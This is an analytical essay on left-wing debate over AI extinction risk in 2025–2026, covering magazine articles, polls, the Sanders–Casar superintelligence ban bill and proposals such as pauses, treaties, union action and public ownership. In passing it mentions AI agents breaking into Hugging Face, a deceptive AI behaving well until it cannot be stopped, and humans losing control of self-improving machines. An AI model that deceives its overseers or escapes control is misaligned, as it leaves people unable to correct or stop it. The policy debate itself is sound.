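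Quotations from a few magazines can show that an opinion has reached prominent places, but not how many people in a movement hold it, because the person collecting them decides where to stop looking. Suppose that each of the four magazines ran 50 articles on AI in a year, and that each article independently had a one in ten chance of calling it autocomplete. The chance that all four magazines ran at least one such article would be about 98 percent. Kagan-Kans could then collect his four quotations even if nine in ten articles took some other view. These numbers are invented, but he doesn't say how many articles he read or how he chose them. His comparison with the right has the same weakness, since it depends on one sentence from each of two magazines and his opinion of a third.

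Magazine articles express their authors' views, and editors often print writers who disagree with each other. *The Nation* ran the comparison of AI with a calculator that Kagan-Kans quotes, but in 2026 it also copublished Lovely's *Obsolete*. Kagan-Kans doesn't mention *Jacobin* or Lovely, though Lovely's *Jacobin* cover story had appeared two years earlier and is the most obvious exception to his claim.

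His evidence supports the narrower claim that several well-known left-wing writers in 2025 treated the limits of language models as settled when they were not. It has even less bearing on extinction, since someone can think AI extremely capable and still expect humanity to survive it, as Dean Ball does. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Kagan-Kans that the left should be using AI to improve public services, but he doesn't believe it poses a strong risk to human civilization.

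### Doctorow and a convert, summer 2026

Cory Doctorow, one of Kagan-Kans's main examples, remained among the left's most prominent critics of AI. In June, Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) introduced him by listing grievances that included layoffs, data centers, lying customer service bots and billboards telling employers to stop hiring humans. A month later, Jain (2026) reported in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* that Doctorow was alert to the circular financing behind the AI boom but not alarmed about AI as an existential threat. This view fits his forecast that bosses will replace workers with bad software, since software that can't do office work is unlikely to be capable of taking over the world.

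The activist whose Common Dreams opinion article is discussed above moved in the opposite direction. He had campaigned all his life against war, colonialism and racism, and had considered AI less urgent than those struggles, as he says many progressives still do. He now calls the race to build more powerful AI "the most urgent threat humanity faces" and wants unions, climate groups and peace movements to make democratic control of it a central demand. His wife had worked on the dangers of AI for years, but he had understood her concerns only "in the abstract" until the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 convinced him. He got some details of the break-ins wrong in ways that made them more frightening.

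*The Progressive* mentioned extinction more casually. Its article *Imagining Our Way Out of Dystopia*, published on September 4, 2026, starts with a family trip in a self-driving Tesla and goes on to truck drivers' jobs and chatbots that write love poems. It then adds the prospect of an AI that takes control of society and leads to "our extinction", which would complete "the ultimate horror story". The writer lists extinction among the public's fears without defending or rejecting the prospect, then turns to a book by the social theorist Jeremy Rifkin about a civilization obsessed with efficiency.

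### The September exchange in Jacobin

*Jacobin* published four articles with incompatible views of AI risk between September 8 and September 24, 2026. Its mostly sympathetic review of *Obsolete* came out on the 8th, the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The page lists Lovely himself as the reviewer, which is almost certainly a mistake, because the review discusses him in the third person and says he takes apart the other camps' arguments "very successfully in most cases".

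The reviewer begins with a friend, a software engineer, who has come to dread the question "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude solves his team's hardest problems within minutes, and his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority. The reviewer admits that Lovely's claim that a tiny group is trying to make everyone obsolete sounds tendentious, even paranoid, but accepts it because the companies have said as much. So the review presents the book mainly as an argument about labor. The summary above the review originally said that AI poses "existential risks, from extreme labor market disruption to security dangers", but a later copy in Jacobin replaces "existential risks" with "major threats". The later wording suits those examples better, since job losses don't threaten human extinction.

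Seymour's article calling the warnings a sales pitch followed on the 16th, and Phillips's article calling the danger real on the 17th. Phillips was probably answering a post on X from the week before, which he quotes, in which Seymour called AI risk "bullshit". He also says that Sanders announced his bill "last week", which dates the writing to about September 10. Seymour's article is more careful than the post and accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. Phillips doesn't address its best points, probably because he had not seen them. Portside, a website that collects articles for left-wing readers, republished Phillips's article on the 18th.

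Marcetic's article on the harm AI is already doing came out in Jacobin on the 24th, the day after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. In its summary, the magazine told readers that they "don't need to wait around for a potential artificial intelligence catastrophe". Marcetic didn't dispute the danger that worried Phillips, but gave it a lower priority.

In 2025 *Jacobin* treated hype and doom as two sides of one mistake. A year later it published both a socialist who believed the warnings and one who called them a trick. The four articles show that the magazine's editors regarded the question as open, but not what its readers thought. Phillips wrote as though he were in a minority, saying that many on the left regard talk of existential risk as bogus. He may be right, but people who argue against their own side often describe themselves as outnumbered.

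### Links and Common Dreams

The socialist journal Links accepted in September that companies might lose control of AI, but called that danger "just the tip of the iceberg" and considered the damage to human thinking more serious. It argues that the algorithms that choose what people see, the platforms that sell their attention and the chatbots that write for them serve the same monopolies, and together teach billions of people to regard capitalism as natural. It warns that the coming generation may be less able to think critically or organize.

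Its evidence for this includes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which people who relied on AI writing tools showed less brain activity and weaker memory, and research linking frequent use of AI to weaker critical thinking. That link may exist because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. Another study it cites, of more than 6,000 children, was about social media, not chatbots, as the article says. Even if all the findings hold, they don't seem to describe a worse danger than losing control of the machines, because people can relearn how to think but can't recover from extinction. A socialist might answer that a public unable to think critically could not organize against any danger, including extinction.

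In November 2026, when Meta's chief AI officer warned that people might lose control of self-improving machines, the news site Common Dreams called the threat "mounting—and potentially existential". It also quoted Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, who wrote on Bluesky that "the risk isn't the software" but the "technofascists" who control it, and that there was no risk of superintelligence arriving. The site ended the article a few lines later by claiming that experts and ordinary people agree on how reckless it is to rush ahead. Lovely shares Prescod-Weinstein's fear of the people who own the technology and disagrees with her only about how powerful it will become.

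Will Fithian, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, shared Seymour's distrust of the companies but reached the opposite conclusion. He noted that the Meta executive had not offered to slow down his own laboratory or asked the government to make him do so. Fithian wanted companies to be legally required to stop training new frontier models immediately, and he wanted the United States to negotiate the same terms with China. He also said that public debate should "stop taking its cues from the AI industry".

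### Reviews of *Obsolete*

Most of what is known about the reception of *Obsolete* comes from its author. Lovely (2026), in *Obsolete is a Financial Times Best Economics Book of 2026!*, lists praise from *Jacobin*, *Vox*, *Fast Company* and *Compact*, which he describes as a magazine of the populist right. The list shows that the book found admirers in several political camps, but it includes only favorable reviews, so it doesn't show how many readers disliked the book.

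In a short notice, the *Financial Times* reviewer accepts Lovely's premise more fully than many left-wing critics would. The reviewer writes that AGI would probably surpass the intelligence of all humans together, that its impact would be existential even under some social control, and that people are astonishingly complacent about the risks. Although it appeared in a business newspaper, the review gives little support to socialists who believe that extinction is a story told to investors, because the reviewer urges readers to worry more about AI, not to invest in it, and praises a book that attacks the industry.

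Lovely, in *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, adds endorsements from Krystal Ball, cohost of the news program *Breaking Points*, and from Bores, who called the book "a masterpiece". Publishers ask for such endorsements from people they expect to be friendly. The adaptations in *The Guardian* and *The Nation* are stronger evidence of interest on the left, since editors had to decide that their mostly left-leaning readers would want them. Lovely says that in the *Guardian* piece he asks readers to stop shaming individuals for using chatbots and start organizing, so he presumably thinks such shaming is common on the left.

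### Polls

Polls sample the whole public, which avoids the problem of hand-picked quotations. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The wording makes agreement easy, because "moderate" may mean a 1 percent chance or a 30 percent chance to different respondents, and "could" is a much weaker claim than "will". In the Politico poll from mid-September, 48 percent wanted a pause, which suggests that many people see the danger without wanting development to stop.

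The Pew Research Center asked a broader question. According to The Progressive, Pew found that half of American adults are worried about AI, and only 10 percent are more excited than worried about its growing use. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction would give the same answer.

All these figures are for Americans in general, so they can't show whether Kagan-Kans's claim about the left is true or whether Democrats support a ban on superintelligence more than Republicans do. They suggest that a left-wing writer who dismisses the risk disagrees with much of the public. To test his claim, a pollster would have to ask self-described left-wingers and everyone else the same questions, with separate ones about extinction, jobs and data centers.

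Votes on data centers show more clearly what people will act on. Giella reports that 70 percent of Americans told Gallup they opposed new AI data centers in their area, and that in the November 2026 elections voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them. Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" to Congress. But the left-wing campaigners whom Phillips describes oppose data centers because of water, electricity and emissions, and many of the voters may never have thought about superintelligence.

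### Politicians and the Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders has gone further than any other well-known figure on the American left in taking the risk seriously. Around the end of 2025 he said that the "science-fiction fear of AI running the world" was "not quite so outrageous a concept". The Independent reported that other progressives in Congress echoed his fears, but its example was Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had warned of "a massive economic bubble" and a crisis like that of 2008. Her concern was that AI would earn less than investors hoped, whereas Sanders worried that it would work too well. In April 2026 he brought American and Chinese AI experts together at the Capitol to discuss common safety standards.

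Other progressives came closer to his position in the autumn. Representative Ro Khanna asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is well short of a ban. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari said that pausing advanced development and banning superintelligence should be Congress's "top priority".

On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency that threatened "the very future existence of the human race". His declaration had no legal force, because only a president can declare a national emergency. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he relied on the warnings of leading researchers and said that those who call him an alarmist were asking the public to trust the billionaires who own the AI companies. Lovely similarly combines expert warnings with distrust of owners, but this doesn't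 show that Sanders got the argument from him, because by then he could have found it in newspapers.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23, took the argument from left-wing magazines into Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains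 or tasks", which arguably describes chatbots already on sale. The later text, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers an AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, preferred "a more measured approach". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, found in December that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. But he is due to chair a different committee, and Trump, who could veto the bill, told the United Nations in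 September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

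## What these writers want done

Lovely has moved from asking for a slowdown to asking for a stop. Phillips wants unions and government to pressure the companies together, and other writers on the left want the public to oversee or own the technology.

### Rules at home, then a treaty

In his 2024 cover story, Lovely left out most of the many policy ideas for reducing extinction risk and focused on the AI safety camp's simplest message, which was to slow down. Supporters hope this would give politicians and the public time to decide whether and how companies develop AI. In response to claims that AI is inevitable, Lovely cited Myers West's example of facial recognition, which looked inevitable in 2018 but which many places have since banned.

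Lovely wants a slowdown written into law because careful companies will be at a disadvantage unless every competitor has to slow down too. He told Current Affairs that American companies had promised to test their models and share the results, but faced no punishment if they didn't. He wants binding domestic rules first, then an agreement between the United States and China, and then a wider international one. Under the domestic rules, industry and government standards bodies would work out best practices together, and a company that ignored them would pay for the damage its model did, which was also the idea behind SB 1047.

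He also wants legal protection for employees who report dangers. He said a company that found a model dangerous could run different tests until one made it look safe, and an employee who told the public would risk their career and a breach of contract. Protection would cost little, but it helps only when insiders recognize the danger, and OpenAI's staff saw an alarm in June 2026 but decided that the test could go on.

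Lovely called his sequence "utopian in some sense". Robinson disagreed, because the United States had signed arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. Lovely expected governments to act only after a smaller disaster, and the Sanders and Casar bill, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face, fits that forecast. He also feared that rules written in a panic would be a "band-aid".

Yudkowsky gave Lovely a far stricter plan. He wants all AI hardware in a limited number of data centers under international supervision, and a treaty that bans everyone, including armies and the CIA, from building a superintelligence. He has also argued for backing a moratorium with the threat of military force. Lovely doesn't propose this himself, but he writes that it follows naturally from believing that AI is much more dangerous than any nuclear weapon.

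### Stopping the Obsoleting Project

By 2026 Lovely thought his earlier caution had been a mistake. In *Help me launch Obsolete* he explains that he had looked for proposals that wouldn't get him "written off as naive", such as giving governments a pause button. He concluded that the only adequate way to avoid the dangers of machines that can fully replace human labor is to stop. This would change the pace of the race, and owners would no longer get to decide whether anyone builds such a machine.

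Garrison Lovely doesn't want to stop all AI. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he quotes a passage from his book that asks for "more AlphaFold and less chatbot psychosis". AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does one job and could never replace a workforce, so a law could easily exempt it. General-purpose models are harder to regulate because companies sell them both to biologists and to employers who want fewer staff. A regulator would have to decide which models to restrict based on what they can do, which nobody knows exactly until they are built.

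The other half of the plan is to decide democratically what to build. OR Books advertises *Obsolete* as containing "a plan for deciding its future democratically", and one of the book's last chapters is called "Actually Democratic AI". In November 2026 Amodei said that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic approach is incompatible with trying to replace people with machines, and that no one voted for this or would if given the chance.

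Lovely is probably right that few people would vote for their own redundancy. But they might vote to go ahead with AI if the ballot question were about curing diseases or beating China. Democratic control would require him to accept that result, even though he would have a strong reason not to if he thinks AI might kill everyone. He can hold both positions only as long as he expects the public to agree with him.

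His model for winning is the Nuclear Freeze, a campaign of the early 1980s that asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. He says its history helped convince him that stopping AI is "ambitious, but eminently achievable", because the movement got Ronald Reagan to reverse himself on arms control. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggests. Neither government adopted the freeze, Reagan won 49 states in 1984, and his main arms treaty came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow. Both superpowers already had more warheads than they could use, so they would have lost little by stopping, whereas no AI company or government thinks it has enough AI.

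Lovely sits on the board of Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that veterans of the climate movement founded to win "democratic control over AI". In *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!* he says he is giving the group his share of the royalties from *Obsolete*. Irreplaceable called a national walkout for October 20, 2026, to "Freeze AI".

### Unions and regulators together

Robinson told Lovely that the state is basically the only actor that can control a corporation, except perhaps "a well-organized and militant union". Phillips argues for using both the state and unions. The question in the caption of the article's opening photo is how labor power and state regulation can form a "pincer movement" against the dangers of AI. The caption also says the left should not demonize whistleblowers as "tech bros" or blue-collar laborers as "class traitors".

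Phillips criticizes leftists who call the warnings a sales pitch, because they tend to treat someone like Coxon as part of the industry's publicity, though he resigned and accused his employers in public. He also criticizes campaigners against data centers for clashing with the electricians and builders who earn a living from them. A movement that insults these people loses those who know what happens inside the laboratories and those who could refuse to build new ones. But avoiding insults won't persuade an electrician to give up a well-paid contract. Unions would need to offer other work, and that takes public money.

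Researchers are the workers with the most power because the companies can't easily replace them. In May 2026 Lovely reported, in an article titled "AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak", that Google DeepMind's British employees had voted to unionize for reasons other than higher pay. If models take over more of the research, a strike by researchers will matter less each year. Staff may also use their power to support the company, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when their threat to leave helped bring Altman back.

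### Could job losses win a ban?

Sterri and Skjelbred give labor a larger role than Phillips does. In *Automation and its Discontents* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2025), they argue that rapid job losses could move unions around the world to demand an international ban on research into the most advanced AI systems.

Sterri and Skjelbred start from an argument by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that safety work can backfire, because the public gets no warning from accidents that were prevented. Those three suggest letting accidents happen and using them to win a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred argue from six premises that unemployment would work better.

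1. Humanity may need a lasting ban on advanced AI research, and governments will enforce one only under lasting public pressure. (They count a temporary moratorium as a ban if it buys time for safety research.)
2. Accidents may not create that pressure. Companies can pass off a small one as a glitch, a large one may come too late, and a deceptive system may behave well until nobody can stop it.
3. AI will put people out of work faster than they can retrain. Some won't try, because they expect AI to take the next job too.
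4. Sudden losses unite workers. Gradual losses let elites buy off discontent, and each worker blames himself for not learning new skills.
5. Unions, with help from small businesses and some employers, will turn the anger into a demand to freeze AI at a level that can't threaten jobs. A freeze at that level would incidentally protect human survival.
6. Mass job losses will come before AI that could kill everyone, because investors won't keep paying for stronger models unless the earlier ones make money.

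The evidence so far suggests that AI is displacing workers more slowly than they expect. They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen as a sign that displacement has begun. In an August 2026 update, the same economists found no widespread displacement, though employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Sterri and Skjelbred expect gradual losses like these, which fall on young applicants, to divide workers.

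Sterri and Skjelbred's fifth premise is the weakest, because unions usually bargain over how employers use a technology, not over what laboratories may invent. When Hollywood's writers struck in 2023, they won limits on the studios' use of AI but none on AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred warn against a ban that covers only use, because investors could fund more research while they waited for the ban to lapse and then release much stronger systems all at once. By that reasoning, the limits unions are most likely to win could make matters worse.

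Workers would also be fighting at a bad moment, because people who have lost their jobs can vote and march but can't strike. British troops defeated the Luddites, whom Sterri and Skjelbred mention as a case of anger over lost work, and Parliament made breaking the machines a capital crime. An international ban would also need China to take part, and there the Communist Party controls the only legal trade union federation.

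Events in 2026 also didn't follow the order their theory predicts. AI agents attacked Hugging Face before any wave of unemployment, and a bill to ban superintelligence reached Congress about two months later. An accident had done more than job losses to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred could reply that the bill stalled, as they would expect when people are alarmed about something that doesn't affect their wages.

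Because the shock has to be sudden, Sterri and Skjelbred say the strategy might mean supporting faster automation and opposing job protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income, positions most socialists will object to. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They admit that the strategy is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise the risk of war, and leave skilled people angry enough to misuse AI.

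Sterri and Skjelbred defend the strategy by arguing that society ordinarily lets firms replace workers with machines, because automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run. But an ordinary employer doesn't want anyone to suffer, whereas this strategy works only if people do. The ban it aims at would also prevent some of the long-run gains that are supposed to justify the harm. Some people would have to hasten automation while others led the revolt against it, and Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the plan, which they have now published, might defeat itself if the public learned of it.

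Socialists could organize before the layoffs, since people will more readily fight to keep their jobs than to prevent a distant catastrophe. That would mean organizing without the sudden shock that Sterri and Skjelbred think is needed to unite workers.

### Public oversight and public ownership

Other left-wing writers want to change who controls the technology. *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?*, written for The Nation about six months after ChatGPT's release, urged Washington to follow European regulators and not to privilege an industry that was already lobbying against rules. It also reported two AI experts' proposal for an international AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In October 2026, Chris Hedges interviewed the Harvard historian Jill Lepore for *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*. She said that technology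 companies should not run something so risky without public oversight. Hedges said in his introduction that the greatest risk is the "military-contracting capitalists" behind the technology, not the technology itself.

The article in Links examines who owns AI systems, who directs them and whose interests they serve, and it argues that the core of the problem is ownership and competition. This suggests public ownership as a remedy, since it would remove the investors who press laboratories for profit and could merge rival laboratories into one. Even Jack Clark of Anthropic has said it is "a real weird thing that this is not a government project".

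The table sets these proposals side by side. Some of them could be combined.

| Proposal | Advocate | How it would reduce the danger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding safety rules, liability and whistleblower protection | Lovely, 2024 | Companies pay for harm, and staff can expose hidden test results | Doesn't bind foreign developers |
| US–China agreement, then a wider treaty | Lovely, 2024 | Each state can hold back without fear that the other will race | Each must be able to check on the other |
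| Stop building machines that replace people, and decide democratically what to build | Lovely, 2026 | Owners lose the power to decide alone | Needs a mass movement soon, and voters may disagree |
| Union power joined to state regulation | Phillips | Companies face pressure from their workers and from the law | Workers lose leverage as AI improves |
| Ban on frontier research, won by unions after rapid job losses | Sterri and Skjelbred | Anger over jobs sustains the ban | May come too late, and depends on workers suffering |
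| International agency for AI | The Nation | Countries coordinate their response | Can't compel a powerful state |
| Public oversight or ownership | Lepore (oversight); Links (diagnosis points to ownership) | Profit no longer decides how fast to go | States race too |

### States as enforcers and owners

Every proposal except the walkout and the strike relies on governments, which have military interests. To enforce a pause, a state would have to know where the advanced chips are, inspect data centers and be able to close them. That knowledge would also help it seize the chips for its own project. If the law exempted military research, the most dangerous work might continue in secret, with no whistleblowers or journalists to expose it.

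Lovely has given reasons to fear this outcome. He told Current Affairs that authoritarian regimes sometimes fall because soldiers refuse to fire on civilians, and that an army of loyal robots would never refuse. In the cover story he complains that the framers of the American Constitution feared the public so much that they built antidemocratic measures into it, so he can't assume that power given to the American government belongs to the American people.

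Yudkowsky's treaty deals with the military problem by binding armies and intelligence agencies as well as companies, though its signatories would still enforce it. Lovely reports wide support for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Noam Chomsky signed a letter calling for one, and Buolamwini, who works on AI ethics, supports the campaign. Apart from the weapons ban, neither Lovely's cover story nor his interview explains how to keep an enforcing state from exempting itself.

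But governments also gain power by racing to build AI. When Lovely spoke to Robinson, the United States was already spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories and restricting exports to stay ahead of China. A race could give officials a weapon that no other country can match. People who fear the state therefore have good reason to prefer a pause that covers the military, even though it would give officials more power to inspect.

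Public ownership is more vulnerable to this criticism. Lovely said that competition between companies had driven most of the recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper driver is "just competition in general", which gets scarier between countries. A nationalized laboratory would still have a foreign rival, and a government might fund it more generously than any investor. Public ownership could make a treaty easier to carry out, since a government can give orders to its own laboratory, but it doesn't give the government a reason to sign one.

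### Allies with other aims

According to Links, the plan that Amodei published in September 2026 would let outside evaluators into the laboratories, set up one standards body for the industry and seek an agreement between governments, including China's. Lovely asked for something similar in 2024. The left could support these measures without trusting Amodei, but if Congress adopted the industry's version, politicians might consider the matter closed. Sterri and Skjelbred compare this with an old socialist argument over whether reforms improve workers' lives or only make them less likely to revolt. Lovely responds by asking for more than the executives offer, because Amodei's plan would let Anthropic keep replacing people, but more slowly.

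Effective altruists have money and access that socialists lack. Lovely asked them to publicize his book, and they are more likely than most socialists to accept his view of extinction risk. But donors can stop paying if a campaign starts to attack private wealth. Lovely gives the best reason for working with effective altruists anyway in a comment on their forum, where he argues that the people building AI hold the real power, at least for now, and "the various people looking to change or stop that project" do not. This is a reason for socialists to postpone their quarrel with effective altruists, but it doesn't settle who would set the movement's aims if it began to win.

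According to Jacobin, Lovely has observed that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, agrees with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, about AI extinction risk. Lovely was pleased that *Obsolete* won praise from the populist right as well as from Jacobin, because he had worried that people would dismiss it as a polemic.

A coalition this broad can block things, since its members need to agree only on what they oppose. They would have trouble agreeing on who should control AI afterward, or on help for the unemployed. The coalition could also obstruct the treaty. Bannon is among the loudest American opponents of the Chinese government, and politicians who need his followers' votes would risk losing them by signing an agreement with Beijing. Praise from the right shows that Lovely has reached those readers, but not that they would accept the rest of his program.

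### Will China join?

Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that if the United States slowed down, "China or somebody else makes faster progress." Lovely calls this argument the "trump card" of the people who want to race. They think America should build the largest possible lead and then use some of it for safety. Lovely replied that no country can see clearly what its rival is doing, so a leading country about to build a "dominant super weapon" would be unlikely to slow down. He called the framing of AI as a clash of civilizations "potentially the most dangerous idea of the 21st century".

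His cover story gives three more replies. Anderljung said that fear of China "isn't a strong enough reason not to regulate AI". Clark said China had moved faster than any other major country to regulate the technology. In June 2023, Helen Toner and two political scientists reported that the Chinese researchers they had interviewed thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind. Much Chinese progress came from reproducing and adjusting foreign research, so Toner and her colleagues expected an American slowdown to slow China too.

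That estimate of the gap is too old to rely on. The argument about copying also has a limit, because a country that is behind can keep copying published work until it catches up. The United States would therefore lose its lead before an American pause slowed China much. Someone who mainly fears Chinese power can't accept that, but someone who fears extinction can, since neither country would be pushing quickly past the existing frontier.

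Yudkowsky says that it isn't in China's interest "to commit suicide along with the rest of humanity". That shared interest helps only if Beijing believes that the danger is real and that Washington will hold back too. Lovely thinks strict rules at home would credibly signal how seriously a country takes the risk, and Bengio told him that governments "have to do both" national and international regulation. Lovely also admits that the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. By the end of the Cold War both sides believed that nobody could win a nuclear war, whereas American and Chinese hawks each fear that the other side could win with AI. Lovely wants governments to treat AI as a global security issue in which everyone loses if humans lose control.

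Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the risks of advanced AI in November 2023. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States had announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents. Such talks can build trust, but neither government has agreed to any limits. Socialists who ask whether China would join a ban also have to ask whether the United States would, since its president has said he will only encourage superintelligence.
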